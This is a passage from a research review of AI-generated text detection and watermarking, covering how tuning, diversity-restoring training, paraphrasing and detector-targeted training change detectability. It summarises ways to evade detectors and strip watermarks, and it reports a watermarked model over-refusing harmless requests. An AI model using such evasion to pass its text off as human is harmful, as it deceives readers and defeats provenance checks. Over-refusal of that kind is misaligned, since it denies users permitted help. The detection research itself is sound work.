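The second rewrite made the text somewhat harder to detect with Jev and RADAR but easier to detect with the other three detectors. A rewriter that wrote exactly like the original authors would have brought every AUROC towards 0.5, but this rewrite moved the AUROCs for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT further from 0.5.

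On the 38 passages with chatbot-style versions by 2026 models, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT scored below chance, at 0.37 and 0.39, meaning they tended to rate the chatbot versions as more human than the human originals. Removing line breaks lowered both scores further, so line breaks were not the cause.

Wang and colleagues don't know why this happened. It resembles the three-token example with the reward on C, where the scoring model assigns low probability to the wording the tuned model uses most. The exaggerated style may have produced a lot of such wording, and both detectors used Falcon models from 2023. If that is the reason, the result may not apply to ordinary chatbot prose.

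At its default threshold, Jev flagged 24% of the human originals as machine-generated. Its lead also did not hold in a small pilot test with output from the commercial tools, where its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.80 for Binoculars and 0.84 for Fast-DetectGPT.

### Training detectors on rewritten text

Developers can respond to paraphrasing by adding paraphrased text to a detector's training data. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 1.55 million texts from several benchmarks, including RAID, which contains machine text that has been paraphrased or disguised in other ways. Eight versions of the detector caught between 76% and 90% of RAID's paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate. The best version caught 97% of the undisguised texts.

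This is far from DetectGPT's 4.6%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. According to Zha and colleagues, RAID's paraphrases come from the rewriter that Krishna and colleagues built. The new detector was therefore trained on the same rewriter's output, and its results on RAID don't show how well it would detect paraphrases from a different one.

In another test, Mady and colleagues used ChatGPT answers that a model had translated, summarised or paraphrased. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on human texts and on machine texts, so guessing gives 50%. Their detector scored 83.5%, compared with 99.7% on ChatGPT's original answers, and nine rival detectors scored between 45% and 67%. The new detector had an advantage because it had trained on other texts from the same dataset, but that does not fully explain its lead, since a RoBERTa model trained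 on the same 1.55 million texts scored only 72%.

Mady and colleagues generated more paraphrases and trained the detector to treat each as equivalent to its original, but this did not improve their best version. They still list sophisticated paraphrasing as an unsolved problem. Small differences between versions of the detector are unreliable, because three training runs that differed only in random seed varied by almost 11 points in detection rate at the 1% false positive rate.

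A detector can resist rewriting and still be inaccurate, as RADAR was. In Perrone and Romano's test, it lost only two points when a model rewrote its own text, the smallest loss of the three detectors. But it had detected only two thirds of the original texts, and its balanced accuracy on the reworded ChatGPT answers was 49%, no better than guessing.

Some detectors use rewriting as evidence. RAIDAR, which Perrone and Romano describe, has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much the text changes. Models tend to change machine text less than human text, as Perrone and Romano also found in their experiment (0.35 against 0.60). Like the other methods, RAIDAR is less reliable on polished human text, which is already closer to what the model would write.

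## Would restoring diversity make text harder to detect?

Training that restores diversity should make machine text harder to detect only if it changes how each text reads, because most detectors judge one text at a time. If a model learns to write ten different stories instead of repeating one, but writes them all in the same chatbot prose, a detector that responds to that prose should still flag all ten.

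Searches of the preprint literature found no study that trained a model to produce more diverse text and then measured how well detectors recognise it, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from theory and from experiments that changed tuned models for other reasons.

### Rewarding answers that are rare and good

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) changes how DPO picks its pairs of answers. Ordinary DPO usually contrasts the highest-scoring answer in a pool with the lowest-scoring one. The paper's method, DivPO, sets a quality cutoff, then prefers the rarest answer above it and rejects the most common answer below it.

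In one task from the Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) paper, a model had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time, and changing the temperature didn't help, because quality fell sharply. DivPO made these details up to 45.6% more diverse than DPO did, at similar or better quality. On story writing, it raised diversity by 74.6%.

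DivPO's effect on a detector depends on how it defines rarity. One version counts how often each word appears across the pool, which steers the model away from "Astrid". Suppose the model instead picks a name with a probability of 0.1% rather than 10%. The surprisal of that token rises from 3.3 to 10 bits, but in a 300-token story this adds only about 0.02 bits per token, far too little to affect a surprisal-based detector. The change might affect a trained detector if it had learned that "Astrid", like "tapestry", suggests a chatbot.

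Another version defines a rare answer as one with high average surprisal under the model itself. Among good answers, training then favours those with higher surprisal, the same kind of quantity that the simplest zero-shot detectors measure. This should raise entropy per token and make the text harder for those detectors to catch. But both versions gave similar gains in variety on the invented people, so we can't tell from variety across answers which effect on detection to expect.

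DivPO can also make the distribution of answers more even than the base model's. It aims to give all good answers similar probabilities, whereas the usual formula leaves equally good answers at their base-model odds. If A, B and C in the three-token example were equally good and each had a probability of one third, the text's average surprisal under the base model would be 1.69 bits, compared with 1.49 for base text. People don't choose evenly among all good answers, so a detector could learn to recognise text in which the choices are too even.

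### Entropy and forward-KL terms

Developers can also change the training objective. Karouzos and colleagues list entropy-constrained reinforcement learning and forward-KL optimisation among the proposed remedies for lost diversity.

A simple way to use entropy is to add a bonus for it. If η is the size of the bonus, training maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the base model) + η × entropy

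and the solution is

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(β/(β + η)) × exp(reward / (β + η))

The exponent is below one, so among equally good answers the bonus acts like a high temperature applied to whole answers. Raters' preference for typical text has the opposite effect. With both, the exponent becomes (β + α)/(β + η), so setting η equal to α would cancel that preference exactly. Token-by-token temperature can't do this.

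But the bonus does not measure similarity to human writing. If η equals β, the exponent is 1/2, and the 10,000 implausible tokens in the earlier example would receive 86% of the probability unless the reward penalized them. An entropy bonus therefore raises entropy per token and variety across answers, but past a certain size it no longer brings text closer to human writing.

Forward KL changes the penalty for differing from the base model. The usual KL divergence averages over texts that the *tuned* model writes, so an answer that the tuned model never gives adds nothing. Forward KL averages log(base ÷ tuned) over texts that the *base* model writes, so it becomes very large if the tuned model almost never gives an answer that the base model often gives.

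The difference matters most when β is small. Here is the three-token example with the reward on C and β = 0.1:

| | Base model | Usual KL | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| Probability of C | 0.20 | 0.9998 | 0.92 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.49 | 0.003 | 0.47 |
| Average surprisal under the base model (bits) | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.24 |

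Forward KL gives more than a hundred times as much entropy, but the text is still mostly C, and its surprisal under the base model has hardly moved. A detector that looks for C would still find it 92% of the time. (At β = 0.5, the value in the earlier example, the two penalties give almost the same probabilities.)

### Varied plans in the same prose

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to keep one part of the base model's distribution and replace the rest. They split writing into a plan, which says what a text is about, and the wording that carries it out. The distribution they want is

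probability of an answer = sum over plans of (pretraining probability of the plan) × (tuned probability of the answer, given the plan)

In pretraining, the method puts a short description before each document, with entries such as topic, domain and action, so that the model learns to use it as a plan. During supervised fine-tuning, the model sees these descriptions but doesn't train on predicting them, so its choice of plans should stay as varied as it was before fine-tuning. Given a prompt, the model first writes a plan and then an answer that follows it.

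Ordinary fine-tuning lost up to six times as much diversity as this method did. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the diversity gap to its base model. The researchers measured diversity by having another language model label each story's genre, location, main character and other attributes, then computing the entropy of the labels. This measures diversity of meaning, but not surprisal per token.

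A rough calculation suggests that the effect on surprisal would be small. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely plans, instead of always following one, adds at most about 10 bits of entropy to a whole answer, or 0.03 bits per token in a 300-token answer. An unusual plan could add more surprisal if the scoring model gives it a low probability, as happened with the astrophysicist capybara, but Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT partly correct for that. Varying the plan would also leave in place the tuned wording, which most detectors seem to rely on.

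This would partly repair the kind of loss that Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3, whose answers became more similar in meaning while their wording stayed varied. If that pattern is common, a model could regain most of its lost variety with little change in detectability.

### What each method should change

Further training on human text trains the model again to predict what people wrote, with no separate objective for diversity. The entropy and variety of its output should therefore rise or fall towards the levels in that text. Of all these methods, this is the most direct attempt to match human writing.

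Experiments support the gains in variety for DivPO and for anchored plans. The other entries below are predictions from the training objectives.

| Training | Entropy per token | Variety across answers | Closeness to human text | Likely effect on detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DivPO, rare words | little change | rises | slightly closer | small, unless favourite words gave the text away |
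| DivPO, high surprisal | rises | rises | closer, until it overshoots | weaker detection by surprisal, until the text becomes too surprising |
| Entropy bonus | rises | rises | closer, until it overshoots | same as for high-surprisal DivPO |
| Forward KL | rises | rises | somewhat closer | weaker detection, if the base model writes like people |
| Anchored plans | little change | rises in meaning | closer in subject, not in wording | small |
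| Further training on human text | moves to the level of that text | moves to the level of that text | closer | weaker detection |

Machine-generated text could still be detected even if its average entropy rose to the human level, because detectors such as DivEye (Basani and Chen) also measure how surprisal varies within a text.

### A limit on any detector

How close machine text is to human text also limits how well any detector can perform. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, state this limit in terms of total variation distance (TV). TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person writes the text and the probability that the machine does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

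TV also equals the largest possible gap between a detector's detection rate and its false positive rate. At any threshold, then,

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates, with the detection rate capped at 100%, gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
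| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Detection is again harder at the strict threshold. A detector can catch 90% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is at least 0.89, which means that the two can hardly overlap.

These values are ceilings, and even the best detector may fall short of them. In the three-token example with the reward on C and β = 0.5, using base text as a stand-in for human writing, the TV for a single token is 0.45 and the AUROC ceiling is 0.85. The best possible detector checks whether the token is C, and its AUROC is 0.72.

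Entropy is a poor guide to detectability. In the forward-KL example, entropy rose from 0.003 to 0.47 bits, but the TV between tuned and base text fell only from 0.80 to 0.72. Training that restores diversity lowers the ceiling on detection only to the extent that it brings the model's probabilities closer to those of human writing.

A detector's performance gives only a lower bound on TV. Pangram flagged 98.5% of tuned continuations in the comparison by Anand and colleagues. If its false positive rate on comparable human texts is close to zero, the TV must be at least about 0.98. Its much lower detection rate for base text doesn't imply a small TV, because Pangram may miss the differences.

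Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder as models improve, because better models imitate human text more closely. They estimated the total variation distance (TV) between GPT-2's output and the kind of web text it was trained on, and found that it fell as the model got larger. To make this computable, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which can lower the TV but not raise it. But GPT-2 is a base model, and alignment tuning moves a model away from human text, so a more capable assistant doesn't necessarily have a lower TV.

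### More text raises the limit

The TV between long texts can be large even when the TV between single tokens or sentences is small. If each text in the three-token example had ten independent tokens instead of one, TV would rise from 0.45 to 0.87, and the AUROC ceiling from 0.85 to 0.99.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply to Sadasivan and colleagues that unless the human and machine distributions are exactly the same, TV approaches 1 as a detector gets more samples from the same source. Someone checking a suspected bot account, for example, can read hundreds of its posts. By their formula, the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², so a single-sample TV of 0.1 requires nine times as many samples as a TV of 0.3.

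In the earlier length example, human and machine text differed by 0.1 bits per token, and average surprisal had an AUROC of 0.66 on one text of 300 tokens. The AUROC would be 0.90 on ten such texts from the same writer and 0.995 on forty. If diversity-restoring training halved the difference to 0.05 bits, the detector would need four times as many texts to do equally well.

How many texts a detector needs also depends on the kind of difference. If one machine text in ten contains a word people never use, and the texts are otherwise identical to human ones, TV is 0.1 and 37 texts are enough for an AUROC of 0.99. If the same TV comes from a slight shift in a bell-shaped score, the detector needs about 170 texts. The 1/TV² rule describes this second, harder case, in which each text provides only a little evidence. Training that removes the words a model overuses could turn the first case into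 the second.

Chakraborty and colleagues found experimental support for the general trend, but some of their estimates look too high. They estimated the AUROC of an ideal detector from sequences of one to six words, and it rose from 0.58 to 0.97 as the sequences got longer. But most six-word sequences appear only once in a collection of 500 passages, so this method would make even two sets of human passages look almost completely different.

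In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it classified texts in pairs. Doubling the independent evidence would raise it only to about 0.81. Pairing also creates many more training examples, which may explain part of the gain. More convincing evidence is that OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors and the ZeroGPT detector improved from roughly 0.5 to 0.9 on longer inputs.

The argument also assumes that all the samples come from one source, which is false when a person mixes chatbot text with their own. It further assumes that the difference between the two distributions is known, which is never fully true because nobody has the exact probabilities of human writing. The argument therefore shows that enough evidence usually exists in principle, but it does not show that an actual detector can use it.

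### Further training on ordinary web text

Xu and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to reversing alignment tuning. They further trained the tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B to predict ordinary educational web pages, then repeated their test of continuations with GPTZero and Pangram. This closed much of the gap between tuned and base text for both models, whether a human or a machine wrote the opening.

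Training the model only to predict web text, with no diversity objective and no detector, was enough to weaken the signs that both detectors respond to. This fits the view that the detectors mostly recognise the effects of tuning.

The test doesn't show that a *useful* assistant can become hard to detect in this way. Training on web pages can make a model worse at following instructions, and a model that has partly turned back into a base model may no longer be much of an assistant. The test also used plain continuations. The same model might return to its chatbot style when asked a question in a chat format, where its tuning applies most directly.

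### Fine-tuning on one author's books

A model can also become harder to detect while its writing gets better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three chatbots to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The chatbots first worked from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors.

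| | Prompted chatbots | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram's detection rate | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero's detection rate | 91% | 0% |
| Expert readers' preference on quality | strongly for the human excerpt | for the machine excerpt, 58% |
| General readers' preference on quality | for the machine excerpt | for the machine excerpt, 70% |

Neither the 28 expert readers, graduates of writing programmes, nor the 516 general readers knew which excerpt came from a machine. The experts' change of mind is more striking than the general readers' because the experts had strongly disliked the prompted excerpts. When judging faithfulness to the author's style, they chose the fine-tuned excerpt 74% of the time.

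Chakrabarty and colleagues connect the reversal to the loss of chatbot habits, especially clichés. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to dislike the excerpts that Pangram rated most likely to be machine-generated. Clichés and other measured features of style accounted for 16.4% of that link before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. Clichés therefore explain part of the original link, but most of it came from something else.

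Training on one novelist brought the model's output closer to that person's writing, which isn't a gain in diversity in the usual sense. The model may well write in fewer styles than the chatbot it started from, although the study didn't measure this. If a narrower model can almost escape detection, then variety across answers isn't what makes text hard to detect.

### When the detector learns too

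The training data for Pangram and GPTZero may not include any text from a model fine-tuned on a single novelist's work. A detector trained on such text could do much better, and some evidence from social media suggests this.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a new classifier to separate each set of replies from human messages. When the prompts described the user, accuracy never fell below 85%. With more advanced methods of imitation, it was still 70% to 80%. Fine-tuning did not make the replies more human-like and sometimes made them easier to detect.

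These accuracies give a lower bound on TV. On an equal mix of human and machine texts, no detector's accuracy can exceed (1 + TV)/2. An accuracy of 85% therefore implies a TV of at least 0.70, and 70% implies at least 0.40, even though the researchers had asked for replies of only one sentence. Part of the gap could come from that instruction, however, since the human messages had no such limit and the classifier could have learned to use length. The human messages also weren't replies to the same posts.

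Base models were again harder to detect than tuned ones, with the lowest detection rates for Llama, Mistral and Apertus. But some of these models differed from people on the most topics and emotions. Pagan and colleagues also found that selecting replies for being hard to detect moved their meaning further from what the real user had written. So text can have a low detection rate and still differ greatly from human writing in ways the classifier doesn't use.

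This study and the one on novelists differ in too many ways to compare directly, including text length and the amount of training data. Still, they suggest that an existing detector gives a poor estimate of how far a new training method has moved text towards human writing. A test of diversity-restoring training would need both existing detectors and new ones trained on the new model's output.

### Training for detectability

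Preference training can make a model's text easier or harder to detect. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model directly against a detector can make its text harder for that detector, and sometimes for others, to recognise.

Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, went the other way. Their method, PUPPET, has a model write five answers to each prompt and gives each answer two scores, one for how machine-like a chosen detector finds it and one for quality. DPO then trains the model to prefer the answer with the best combined score over the one with the worst. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector, the results were:

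| Task | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Quality score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers to questions | 0.971 → 1.000 | 82.5% → 100% | 22.9 → 25.8 |
| News summaries | 0.928 → 0.998 | 58.5% → 96.5% | 26.5 → 28.0 |
| Essays | 0.870 → 0.993 | 10.5% → 84.5% | 6.77 → 7.19 |

For the first two tasks, the quality score measures word overlap with human-written answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. In these tasks, the text therefore shared more wording with the human answers even though it became easier to tell from human text by another measure. The essay score is a grade out of 9 given by another model.

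Quality rose on all three tasks, but training for the detector score as well probably limited the gain. When Saito and colleagues trained for quality alone, the essay grade rose by about 0.8, compared with 0.42 under PUPPET.

The gains were also mostly limited to the detector used in training. For models trained with the OpenAI detector, RADAR's AUROC rose by 0.016 on average and MAGE's fell by 0.007. Three other detectors were already almost perfect on this text, so they had little room to improve. This limitation suits a provider that wants to recognise its own model. The OpenAI detector's AUROC for separating Llama's text from Qwen's was between 0.59 and 0.78 before PUPPET and between 0.94 and 0.99 after it.

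DivPO and PUPPET both change how DPO's preferred answers are chosen, so a developer could combine them to reward good answers that are rare and that the provider's own detector can detect. These goals would conflict if "rare" meant high surprisal and the detector relied on low surprisal, but they should conflict much less if "rare" meant an unusual plot or opinion and the detector relied on wording.

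## Would restoring diversity weaken watermarks and other provenance records?

Restoring diversity would probably make watermarks easier to detect, provided that it raises entropy per token. A watermark is a statistical pattern in which tokens are selected, so it is weak when one token is usually far more likely than the others. The loss of diversity that helps many zero-shot detectors therefore weakens watermarks. Provider logs and signed metadata depend much less on how predictable a text is.

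### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that many later ones build on. Before each token, the software does four things:

1. It feeds the previous token, and in the private version a secret key, into a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share γ of all tokens.
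3. It adds a bonus δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red token by e^δ.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

Anyone who knows the rule and the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without the prompt or the language model. A writer who doesn't know the lists should hit the green one with a share γ of their tokens. For a text of T tokens, the test is

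z = (green tokens − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

A z-score above 4 happens by chance in about 3 of 100,000 texts. One watermarked passage in the paper had 36 tokens, and the green list covered a quarter of the vocabulary. By chance, 9 tokens would be expected to be green, but 28 were, which gives a z-score above 7.

The random lists determine the false positive rate, so formal or second-language writing should be no more likely than other writing to be wrongly flagged. Repeated phrases are an exception because they score the same way each time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each phrase only once. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) say in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* that even this may not be enough, because some phrases are common in all writing. For each method, they tried 50 keys, kept the one that behaved most like pure chance, and checked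 its false positive rate on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

### Why a watermark needs entropy

Suppose the model has only two plausible next tokens, one green and one red, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2. The green token's odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. If the two tokens started at 50/50, the software picks the green one 88% of the time. If they started at 99/1, it picks the green one 99.9% of the time when green is the likely token and 6.9% when it is the unlikely one, an average of 53.4%, which is hardly more than chance.

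| Starting probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Green tokens | Tokens needed for an average z of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 88.1% | 28 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 71.8% | 85 |
| 99/1 | 0.08 | 53.4% | about 3,450 |

About half of all texts at these lengths would still score below the threshold. But z = 4 is very strict, and a detector that allowed a 1% false positive rate would need only about a third as many tokens.

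Real text mixes open and closed choices, and the open ones provide most of the watermark signal. If one position in ten is a 50/50 choice and the rest are 99/1, the average text reaches z = 4 after about 850 tokens. If two positions in ten are open, the average text reaches it after about 370. Training that restored a modest number of open choices could therefore more than halve the length of text a watermark detector needs.

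In their own test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token news continuations at z = 4. They detected every text in the top three quarters by entropy, and the texts they missed tended to be memorised passages or templates such as lists of times and dates. But the texts were generated by OPT-1.3B, a base model, so the result probably overstates how well the same watermark would work in a chatbot.

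### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark in Google's Gemini. SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament. A secret key and the last four tokens determine a random score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with a new set of scores for each round. In a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. It pairs them at random and advances the higher-scoring token in each pair, breaking ties at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

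To test a text, the detector recomputes the scores of its tokens and averages them over all rounds. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text scores higher. The researchers generally used 30 rounds.

The need for entropy is easy to see in a single pairing. The chance that both candidates are the same token is the sum of the squared probabilities. In that case there is nothing to choose, and the winner's score averages 1/2. If the candidates differ, the higher of two random scores averages 3/4. Combining the two cases gives

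average first-round score = 3/4 − 1/4 × (sum of squared probabilities)

which is 0.625 at 50/50, 0.545 at 90/10 and 0.505 at 99/1. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, use this formula to show that entropy puts a ceiling on the score. They also found a strong positive association between entropy and watermark signal at 2,000 token positions in text from a tuned Llama 3.2 model.

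Each round also uses up some of the entropy, leaving less for the next. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore weakened every round. SynthID-Text's detection rate rose from 68.3% to 74.5% on 150-token texts, at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

### Do tuned models carry weaker watermarks?

Dathathri and colleagues note that RLHF can reduce entropy and that larger or more advanced models also tend to have lower entropy, but they did not compare a model before and after tuning. *WatME* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to that comparison by testing the base model Llama 2 7B and Vicuna v1.5 7B, which other researchers built by tuning Llama 2. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the green-list watermark.

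| Task | Llama 2 (base) | Vicuna (tuned) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.889 | 0.787 |
| Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.842 | 0.742 |
| Web text (C4) | 0.972 | 0.968 |

According to the paper's summary, detection was 10% lower in the tuned model. That holds for the two question-answering tasks, where the tuned model also had markedly lower entropy per token, but detection barely fell on web text. A watermark variant that uses the same green list at every position showed the same pattern. This fits the earlier finding that a tuned model is most certain when it continues its own answers in the assistant role, where one model's median entropy was even lower than in the 99/1 example. However, the comparison didn't control for answer length, which could account for some of the gap.

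Another measurement suggests that a tuned model leaves little room for a watermark. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 gave a single token more than half the probability in at least 90% of cases.

Watermarks still work on tuned models if the text is long enough. In tests by Chen, Wu and colleagues, SynthID-Text detected about 75% of the 150-token texts from two tuned models and about 93% of the 250-token ones, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But these texts started from C4 web pages, the kind of material on which tuning did little harm in the Vicuna comparison.

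Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, compared prompts instead of models. For a tuned Gemma model, watermark accuracy was about 10 points lower on the fifth of prompts with the least entropy than on the fifth with the most. A detector based on average log-likelihood also did worse on the low-entropy prompts. Its task was to tell Gemma's answers from those of Mistral, another tuned model, and both models tend to give the same answer when a question has only one sensible answer. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that low entropy helps zero-shot detectors.

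Computer code also tends to have low entropy. After "import numpy as", for example, almost any programmer or model will write "np" (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Invisible Entropy*). On the HumanEval coding problems, the zero-shot and trained detectors tested in that paper had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.55. The green-list watermark reached 0.904, but it cut the share of problems the model solved from 33.4% to 25.3%. Low entropy therefore hurts a watermark wherever it occurs, but it helps a zero-shot detector only where the model is more certain than people are.

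Combining watermarks with classifiers helps because they fail in partly different cases. On the lowest-entropy fifth of prompts, Bahri and Wieting raised accuracy from 75% to over 95% by adding a RoBERTa classifier's score to the watermark score. They had trained the classifier on text from the same models, which is realistic for a provider but not for an outsider.

### What restored diversity would change

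The three-token example shows how the two signals can diverge. It uses a one-round SynthID-Text watermark on text from the base model and both tuned versions (β = 0.5).

| | Base model | Reward on A | Reward on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.49 | 0.64 | 1.27 |
| Average surprisal under the base model (bits) | 1.49 | 1.12 | 1.95 |
| Average watermark score | 0.655 | 0.554 | 0.628 |
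| Tokens needed for an average z of 4 | about 170 | about 1,360 | about 240 |

Tuning weakens the watermark whether the reward is on A or C. A reward on A makes the text more predictable to the base model, which improves a surprisal-based detector, but a reward on C makes that detector worse too. Returning to the base probabilities would strengthen the watermark in either case.

Forward KL looks particularly good by this measure. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, detecting a one-round watermark would take nearly half a billion tokens under the usual KL penalty but about 3,000 under forward KL. A detector that looks for C would still work almost as well.

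Of the other methods in the previous section, an entropy bonus and the version of DivPO that prefers high surprisal should also help watermarks. Anchored plans and the version of DivPO that counts rare words should make little difference because they barely change entropy per token.

These are predictions, and the closest experiment changed the temperature rather than the training. Fernandez and colleagues had a tuned Llama 3.1 8B rewrite English Wikipedia passages while adding a watermark. The watermark was easier to detect at higher temperatures. For outputs of 400 to 600 tokens, the median p-value (the probability of a signal at least that strong arising by chance) was 0.015 at a temperature of 0.8, 0.00015 at 1.0 and 0.000000007 at 1.2. Similarity in meaning to the originals, on a scale where 1 is identical, fell only from 0.960 to 0.946.

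Strict sampling settings could cancel the benefit of restored diversity for watermarking. SynthID-Text works on the probabilities that remain after temperature and cutoffs are applied, so these settings can remove entropy that training had restored. At the low temperature that made the base and tuned Llama-3-70B almost equally predictable, either model would have left little entropy for a watermark.

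The watermark itself can also reduce output diversity. The Gumbel watermark gives each token a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1 and always picks the token with the highest u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Averaged over all possible keys, this is the same as ordinary sampling, but as Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) point out in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, with one fixed key the same prompt gives the same answer every time. SynthID-Text also makes answers to the same prompt somewhat more alike, though less so than the Gumbel watermark at the same detectability. Dathathri and colleagues describe stricter versions of SynthID-Text that preserve more variety but are harder to detect. A watermark could therefore undo some of the diversity a provider had restored.

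### Watermarks can undo some of the alignment

Alignment tuning weakens watermarks, and watermarking can also make a tuned model less aligned. Verma and colleagues tested four tuned models with the green-list and Gumbel watermarks. All four gave less truthful answers to TruthfulQA, and the drop was larger with the green list. The effects on safety varied by model. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but only because it refused more requests of every kind. Its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with the Gumbel watermark.

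Verma and colleagues attribute the green-list result to the fact that a token's colour has nothing to do with its meaning. A refusal or a correct fact may depend on one word, and that word is as likely as any other to be red. The Gumbel result is more surprising, because that watermark leaves the average probabilities unchanged. They think fixing the randomness still changes which texts the model produces.

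Google had better results with SynthID-Text. Across about 20 million Gemini responses, the rates of positive ratings with and without the watermark differed by 0.01%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the schemes differ and users may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that contains an error.

Restoring entropy might make this problem worse, because a watermark has more influence on a less certain model. In the *WatME* experiments, the green-list watermark cut the base model's accuracy on school mathematics from 11.2% to 5.6%, but the tuned model's only from 17.5% to 13.9%. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) finds that leaving low-entropy tokens unwatermarked doesn't fully prevent factual errors. Many of the tokens that state a fact have entropy above the cutoff, so the watermark still affects them.

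Verma and colleagues propose a different remedy, Alignment Resampling. The model writes two to four watermarked answers, and a separate reward model picks the best. With four candidates, truthfulness matched or exceeded that of the unwatermarked models, and the reward model's choice barely affected detection. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the green list and two candidates, the share of missed texts went from 6.5% to 6.4%. (The false positive rate in this test was about 6%, far too high for accusing anyone.)

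Picking the best of several answers would improve an unwatermarked model too, so the result shows that extra computation can offset the damage without removing it. This selection also narrows the answers to any one prompt towards those the reward model scores highly, but it doesn't harm the watermark, because every candidate already contains it.

### Watermarks after paraphrasing

A paraphrase introduces new tokens that match the watermark's secret pattern only by chance. Chen, Wu and colleagues measured how detectable SynthID-Text remained in 250-token texts from a tuned Llama 3.2 model, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

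| Change to the text | Detection rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 93.8% |
| Random replacement of some tokens | 81.1% |
| Translation into another language and back | 51.8% |
| Rephrasing by a GPT model | 12.7% |
| Rewriting by Krishna and colleagues' paraphraser | 8.7% |

Zero-shot and trained detectors withstand paraphrasing better than watermark detection does. When a Gemini model paraphrased watermarked answers, Bahri and Wieting found that watermark detection fell almost to chance, while most other detectors were still about 70% to 80% accurate. A tuned model that rewrites text keeps the general chatbot style but removes the watermark, which depends on particular tokens.

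Some watermark designs survive paraphrasing better than others. *WatME* divides groups of synonyms between the green and red lists, so that a suitable green word is usually available. After paraphrasing by a Llama 2 chat model, its AUROC on school mathematics fell from 0.955 to 0.910, while that of an ordinary green-list watermark fell from 0.885 to 0.745. On factual questions, both scores fell sharply, to 0.673 for *WatME* and 0.528 for the ordinary watermark.

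Longer text also makes watermarks easier to detect. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), people paraphrased watermarked passages by hand. When each writer's passages were pooled, the detector could identify the watermark for almost all writers at z = 4 after about 800 tokens. One skilled paraphraser had not supplied enough text for the watermark to be detected.

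Higher entropy should make a watermark somewhat more robust to light rewriting. If a quarter of the signal remains, detection takes sixteen times as much text, or about 440 tokens in the 50/50 example and 1,350 in the 90/10 one. After a complete rewrite no signal remains, so the original model's entropy makes no difference.

### Adding a watermark by rewriting

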